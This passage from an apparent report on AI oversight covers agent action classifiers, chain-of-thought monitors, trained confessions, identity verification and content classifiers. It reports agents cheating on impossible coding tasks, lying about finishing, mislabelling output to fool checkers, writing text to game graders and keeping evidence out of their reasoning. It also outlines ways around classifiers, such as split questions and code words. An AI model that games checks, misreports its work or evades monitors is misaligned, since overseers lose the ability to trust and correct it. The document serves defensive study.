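The error rates given earlier for auto mode are for both passes together. The table separates them.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through dangerous actions that the first pass caught. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

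In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Hiding the agent's arguments doesn't prevent this mistake, because the words that misled the classifier came from the user.

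When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its task as a user message, so a task the first agent chose looks like the user's own request. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the record still shows who chose it. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, because the second agent may have been hijacked by something it read.

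Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving the classifier more information without giving it the agent's own account. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and clearer rules on sharing data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

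These facts matter because the same command can be safe or harmful depending on the state of the project. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one could be a leak. Anthropic also applies a source rule to where data is going, by letting users list the repositories, storage and domains they trust. The classifier treats sending data anywhere else as a possible leak.

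Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid to work on a coding task. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

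### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome agent faces the same problem on web pages, because its planning model has to read a page to decide what to click. Parker explains that the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't poison it directly.

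Parker gives the example of a user shopping for a T-shirt. The planner reads the shop's page and proposes adding a shirt to the cart, the critic approves, and Chrome carries out the click. If a planted review led the planner to propose opening the user's email instead, the critic could veto that step because it has nothing to do with buying a shirt. The planner would get feedback and try again, and after repeated failures it could hand the task back to the user. A review that steered the planner towards an overpriced shirt would be harder for the critic to catch, since adding that shirt to the cart also fits the goal.

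The protection depends on what the metadata contains, and Parker doesn't list the fields. If the planner writes part of the metadata, a hijacked planner could pass the attacker's words to the monitor in its description of the action. Without published error rates, nobody outside Google can tell how often the monitor vetoes a useful click or approves a harmful one.

### What reasoning adds to actions

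OpenAI's research supports showing a monitor more. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared three monitors. One saw only the agent's chain of thought, one saw only its tool calls, their results and its final answer, and one saw everything. Each had to predict something about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. The researchers scored them by

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate).

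A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

The difficulty is knowing the right answer. The researchers used three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** They change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that it affected the agent. For instance, they add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer to a multiple-choice question is D.
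- **Process.** They choose mathematics and physics problems with only a few valid methods, so an agent that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them. The monitor has to find evidence of which.
- **Outcome.** They set tasks in which the result itself gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible but all its tests pass, the agent must have tampered with something.

Intervention tests have to correct for the times an agent would have picked D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor's recall counts as 100% if it attributes at least 71% of them to the hint.

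OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, in almost every setting, a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. A monitor that saw everything generally did best. Agents that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning.

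The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete record of what happened inside the model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The monitor can fill in that step, so nothing is lost. They also corrected the intervention tests, which had counted some cases where changing the prompt appeared to have an effect only by chance. The new method uses some of the agent's answers to select cases and the rest to score the monitor. This removed an apparent decline in one test of whether monitors can spot deliberate underperformance.

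Seeing the agent's reasoning helps a monitor less when the agent can misbehave without much thought. In one set of tasks, the agent's tools didn't work, and it could lie just by claiming that it had finished. Monitors missed some of these lies because the agent didn't need to reason about them. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases during training in which text in the agent's final answer fooled the monitors. The text seemed designed to get a higher score from the model that graded the answers.

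That finding suggests treating an agent's reasoning differently from what it tells other people. Another experiment supports this. Researchers asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", then gave a monitor either the agent's reply or the reasoning behind it. The reasoning improved monitoring more. OpenAI concludes that the models weren't forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their reasoning.

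### A newer model that writes less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the comparison with a newer agent. Monitors given Astra's reasoning still did substantially better than those given only its actions. But across most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none.

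The agent's wording can also mislead. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof that Astra was hiding anything, but a monitor that accepts the milder description will miss the cheating whether or not Astra meant to hide it. Tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors also show that a capable model can sometimes keep incriminating material out of its reasoning.

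OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only an agent's actions to catch many highly destructive ones, because an action like deleting a database is incriminating regardless of what the agent was thinking. It expects such a monitor to struggle with subtler behaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work in safety research.

This helps explain why Anthropic's classifier did worse with more text and OpenAI's monitors did better. Anthropic's classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which the agent's opinion can't establish. OpenAI's monitors mostly had to work out what had influenced an agent or whether it had cheated, and the agent's reasoning often contains direct evidence of both. The experiments also differ in other ways. Anthropic used a small set of overeager actions and reports only one result for adding the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it isn't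 clear which made the classifier do worse.

### Confessions as trained self-report

Another approach is to train the agent to give an honest account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain.

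During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the agent loses no reward by admitting a fault. In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The agent labels an 11-word sentence "(12)" and continues in the same way, apparently to satisfy whoever checks the letter. In its confession, it admits that it didn't meet the requirement.

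OpenAI reports an error figure of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the probability that the agent broke its instructions *and* didn't confess. It isn't the share of violations that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the agent broke its instructions:

share unconfessed = 0.044 / share of answers that broke instructions.

About 9% of the violations went unconfessed if half of the answers broke instructions, and 22% if a fifth did. The 4.4% also leaves out false confessions, in which the agent reports a violation that didn't happen.

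In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to score both the agent's main answers and its confessions. The agent learned to exploit the weak model in its main answers, which got worse by a stronger judge's standards. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

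OpenAI calls its work on confessions a small-scale proof of concept, and the results may not hold for a more capable model or a harder task. A judge can check an admission by looking at the part of the answer it mentions. Checking a claim that nothing went wrong can take as much work as checking the whole answer, so a false "all fine" is much harder to catch. Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from honest confusion, which rewarding honesty will not fix. A confession also arrives after the answer, so it is better suited to audits than to deciding whether a payment should go ahead.

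### Judges that know who wrote the text

A monitor may also be swayed by who it thinks wrote a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four language models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. They kept the text the same and changed the stated author to another language model or a person of a given nationality. When they named no author, the models' ratings were very similar. When they attributed statements to a Chinese person, agreement fell in all four models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

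Models can also favour their own work when it isn't labelled as theirs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied models that scored their own texts higher than others' when human readers saw no difference in quality. Models that the researchers had made better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

Both studies concern opinions and prose, and the second used models that are now old, so they don't show how lenient a current monitor would be towards a dangerous command. They still give reason for caution, because Claude Code and Chrome each use a reviewer from the same family as the agent. Removing the agent's prose probably helps, since a bare command gives few clues about which model wrote it. Using the same family may also have an advantage. Guan and colleagues, who used only OpenAI models as monitors, acknowledge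 that these may have understood the reasoning of OpenAI's agents unusually well.

A developer can test for this bias by showing the monitor the same action with different stated authors, such as the user's own assistant, a rival company's agent and an unknown script. If the verdict changes even though each author has the same permissions, the monitor is giving the name too much weight.

### Using the account as evidence

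How much an account should change a monitor's estimate depends on how often harmful and harmless actions come with that kind of account:

new odds of harm = old odds × P(account | harmful) / P(account | harmless).

Suppose that one action in a hundred is harmful. If 95% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones come with a reassuring explanation, seeing one barely changes the probability of harm. If 40% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones come with reasoning about getting around a rule, such reasoning is 80 times as common among harmful actions, and seeing it raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a monitor should give admissions more weight than reassurances.

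A system can apply this by separating the two uses. One reviewer decides whether the user authorised the action, using the user's messages, the action and facts collected by software. Another reads the agent's reasoning and can raise an alarm but can't overturn a block, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help the agent get an action approved. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, because a model that conceals its reasoning may still propose an action that breaks a rule, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning.

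The separation has drawbacks. Each reviewer adds its own false alarms. The reasoning may also repeat text from a hostile web page, so an attacker could provoke alarms to stop legitimate work. And if the first reviewer wrongly blocks an action, a good explanation from the agent can't reverse the decision.

The system can still use the agent's explanation to decide what to check. If the agent asks to cancel a job and states that it belongs to the user, software can look up the job's owner in the cluster's records and pass the result to the reviewer. Claude Code already does something similar when it gives the classifier the current state of the repository before commands that could discard unsaved work. The user's permission to cancel "my job" would then cover this job because the cluster's records list the user as its owner, regardless of what the agent wrote.

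## Users' declarations of identity and purpose

Users can also lie to an AI system about who they are or what they want. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in a mail server, and a criminal may send the same request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one reason it gave for strict safeguards was that questions that help security professionals and biologists can be dangerous in other hands. The company running the model can believe what the user says, verify who the user is, or judge the request and its context.

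A user's claim to be a tester is a self-declaration, the weakest grade of evidence. Believing it takes no effort, but a criminal can make the same claim as easily as a tester can. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, according to Anthropic, bad actors present dangerous requests as ordinary research.

A statement that works against the user's own request deserves more weight, because hardly anyone gains by making such a statement falsely. Anthropic prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, even from verified users, and OpenAI automatically adds protections for anyone who gives an age under 18 when signing up.

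### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers judge the request and the model's answer. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow. They use it to generate artificial conversations, then train a classifier on them.

The first version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

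*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it, or have the model use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Such attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another.

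The new version reads the answer together with the prompt:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe scores the exchange. Like the role probes described earlier, it uses the model's internal activity, so it costs almost nothing to run. It averages its recent scores to keep a single odd word from stopping an answer.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
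3. The system combines the two scores as *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier), where each *z* is an estimate of the log-odds of harm. If *z* is too high, the system blocks the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

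| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

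The new design uses much less compute than the older one. If the older design needed about as much as the published first version, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute used to run the model.

The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%, but their own copy of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop. One vulnerability is also too few to estimate a rate from. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about four, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. More reassuringly, no attack got all eight questions answered in comparable detail.

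The refusal rate can also be higher for particular users even when the average is low. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so biologists and chemists probably see more refusals than most people.

### Permission is not in the text

A classifier can refuse nearly everyone who asks how to make a nerve agent because hardly anyone needs to know, but many honest people need exploit code. Reading the whole exchange can show that a request is for a working exploit, but not whether the owner of the mail server has agreed to the test. A pasted contract doesn't prove that the owner agreed, because a criminal could have forged it, and the refund approval has the same limit.

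Without that information, a company can only decide how much to block. Anthropic chose to block a lot when it launched Fable 5. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions but affected most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

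Later changes moved the threshold in both directions. After the discovery of a way around the safeguards, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for a time. When it returned, its new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The new rules allow questions about symptoms and lab results but still restrict virology and toxicology.

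Cybersecurity safeguards can reduce a model's performance even for people who never ask about security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) cites a benchmark on which Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo describes the tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity.

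### One model with two sets of safeguards

Verified access lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people who have shown who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing useful work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through separate programmes.

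Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which also cover the company's Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools |
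| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must provide further evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as in a public registry, and usually considers a screenshot or LinkedIn profile insufficient. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the highest tier.

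These checks establish who the applicant is and what kind of work they do, but seldom whether they have permission for a particular test. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is still a self-declared promise about future conduct, although a known organisation has more to lose by breaking it than an anonymous user does.

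Approval doesn't remove all safeguards. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Classifiers can still block a request, and the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could give further proof that they were defenders. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations complete an application, and OpenAI makes their answers and attestations part of the contract, so it has a legal remedy if they are false.

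According to OpenAI, the current Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra. The Daybreak Red tier also reduces refusals on Astra and gives organisations access to specialised security models, the newest of which needs separate approval. Users in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can still block a request that looks offensive, abusive or too ambiguous.

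### How much a verified identity changes the odds

A simple example shows why a company might trust a verified user with more. Suppose that one in a hundred people asking for exploit code is an attacker. The identity check admits 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the attackers. Among verified users, the share of attackers falls to

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 0.00025,

or about one in 4,000. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker might pass more often by using a stolen account.

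By the rule used earlier for refunds, the company should answer unverified users only if the harm an attacker could do is less than 99 times the harm of refusing an honest user. For verified users, the limit rises to about 4,000 times. This could justify giving verified testers exploit code while still refusing to help anyone with the mass destruction of data, because the harm could be far above either limit.

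The check may also leave an honest researcher who can't get verified worse off than before the programme existed. In the example, the share of attackers among unverified users rises from 1% to nearly 5%, so the company has more reason to restrict them.

### From a stated birth date to a predicted age

Online services have long asked users for a birth date, which a child can easily falsify. ChatGPT now also estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about.

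ChatGPT applies teen protections when the model predicts that a user may be under 18, even if the user gave an adult birth date. These protections limit graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and some other content. OpenAI also uses the more restrictive setting when it has too little information or isn't confident about the user's age.

An adult placed in the teen version by mistake can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It sends OpenAI a birth date or an age estimate and deletes the selfie and ID within seven days.

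In its descriptions, OpenAI admits that the age predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, it would classify about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults. The system may have improved since. OpenAI indefinitely postponed the launch of a planned "adult mode" with erotic content.

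That figure doesn't measure how often adults are mistaken for children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* covers complaints from such adults. If one user in ten were a minor and the system caught 88% of minors but also flagged 5% of adults (an invented rate), it would flag 88 minors and 45 adults per 1,000 users, so about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults.

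Appeals correct only one of these errors, because an adult in the teen version has a reason to complain and a 15-year-old with adult access doesn't. A company that judges its system by the number of appeals will therefore notice only when it restricts too many people. The same is true of exploit code, since defenders will report wrongful refusals but attackers won't report answers they shouldn't have received.

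### Stolen accounts, insiders and people left out

A thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges, so OpenAI and Anthropic are making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required a physical key for individual members since 1 October 2026, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Anthropic limits API keys (passwords that let software use the model) to seven days in Defense Access, and will stop allowing them there on 15 December.

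Stronger logins don't stop an owner from lending an account. For example, OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once someone has verified their age, so a teenager using a parent's verified account would get adult access. Continuing to predict age after verification could catch this, but it would also wrongly flag some adults who had already shown an ID.

Verifying an organisation leaves a similar gap, because the verifier doesn't choose who uses the account. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check at the time covered the organisation, not each user. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval for Defense Access still applies to every user in the organisation. The two higher tiers limit the number of users and require organisations to attest that they run background checks.

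An insider can pass all of these checks and then misuse the access, which is the main reason to keep monitoring verified users. The monitor can look for activity that no tier allows, or work that doesn't fit what the organisation said it does. But an employee who attacks a system the company could plausibly test will look much like a colleague doing legitimate work.

Verification also excludes honest people. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days, but it reserves exploit development for organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a public credit must have at least a year of registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Someone who has just started working alone can't meet these conditions, however skilled or honest. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone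 under 18.

The companies reply that most security work doesn't need special access, since the ordinary models can review code and fix known flaws. Approval can also be quick. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes Claude Code refusing a request and Anthropic approving "dual-use" work a few days after the application. But verification can also go wrong for users who qualify. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and told their users to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

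### The privacy cost of each check

Checking identity requires people to hand over documents, but judging their behaviour also intrudes on their privacy. An adult using ChatGPT can either let OpenAI infer their age from their activity or, if verification is available, avoid this by showing a face or an ID to Persona, an outside company. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". OpenAI does not receive the ID itself, but users have to trust Persona.

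Content checks on security requests can also require storing conversations. Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a task into many requests that look harmless alone, so checking each one without keeping a record would miss the pattern. Anthropic says that it won't train models on this data, that it logs all human access to it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some organisations can get an exemption, which protects their clients' secrets but gives Anthropic less evidence if an insider misuses the model.

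### Verifying permission for one target

A company could rely less on both identity and behaviour by checking permission for each test. Anthropic already asks customers who apply through a cloud provider to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. It could ask a tester to prove control of a target in the same way, for instance by placing a code on the mail server, and then allow exploit work against that server only. A client could place the code for an outside tester. A newly independent researcher could then show that they have permission to test the server, which the classifier can't determine from the request.

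An attacker who had already broken into the server could pass the check by placing the code there. A researcher looking for flaws under a company's public bounty programme has permission to test its systems but no control over them, so the model provider would need to check the programme's rules instead. Once the user has a working exploit, the provider can't ensure that they use it only on the server they named.
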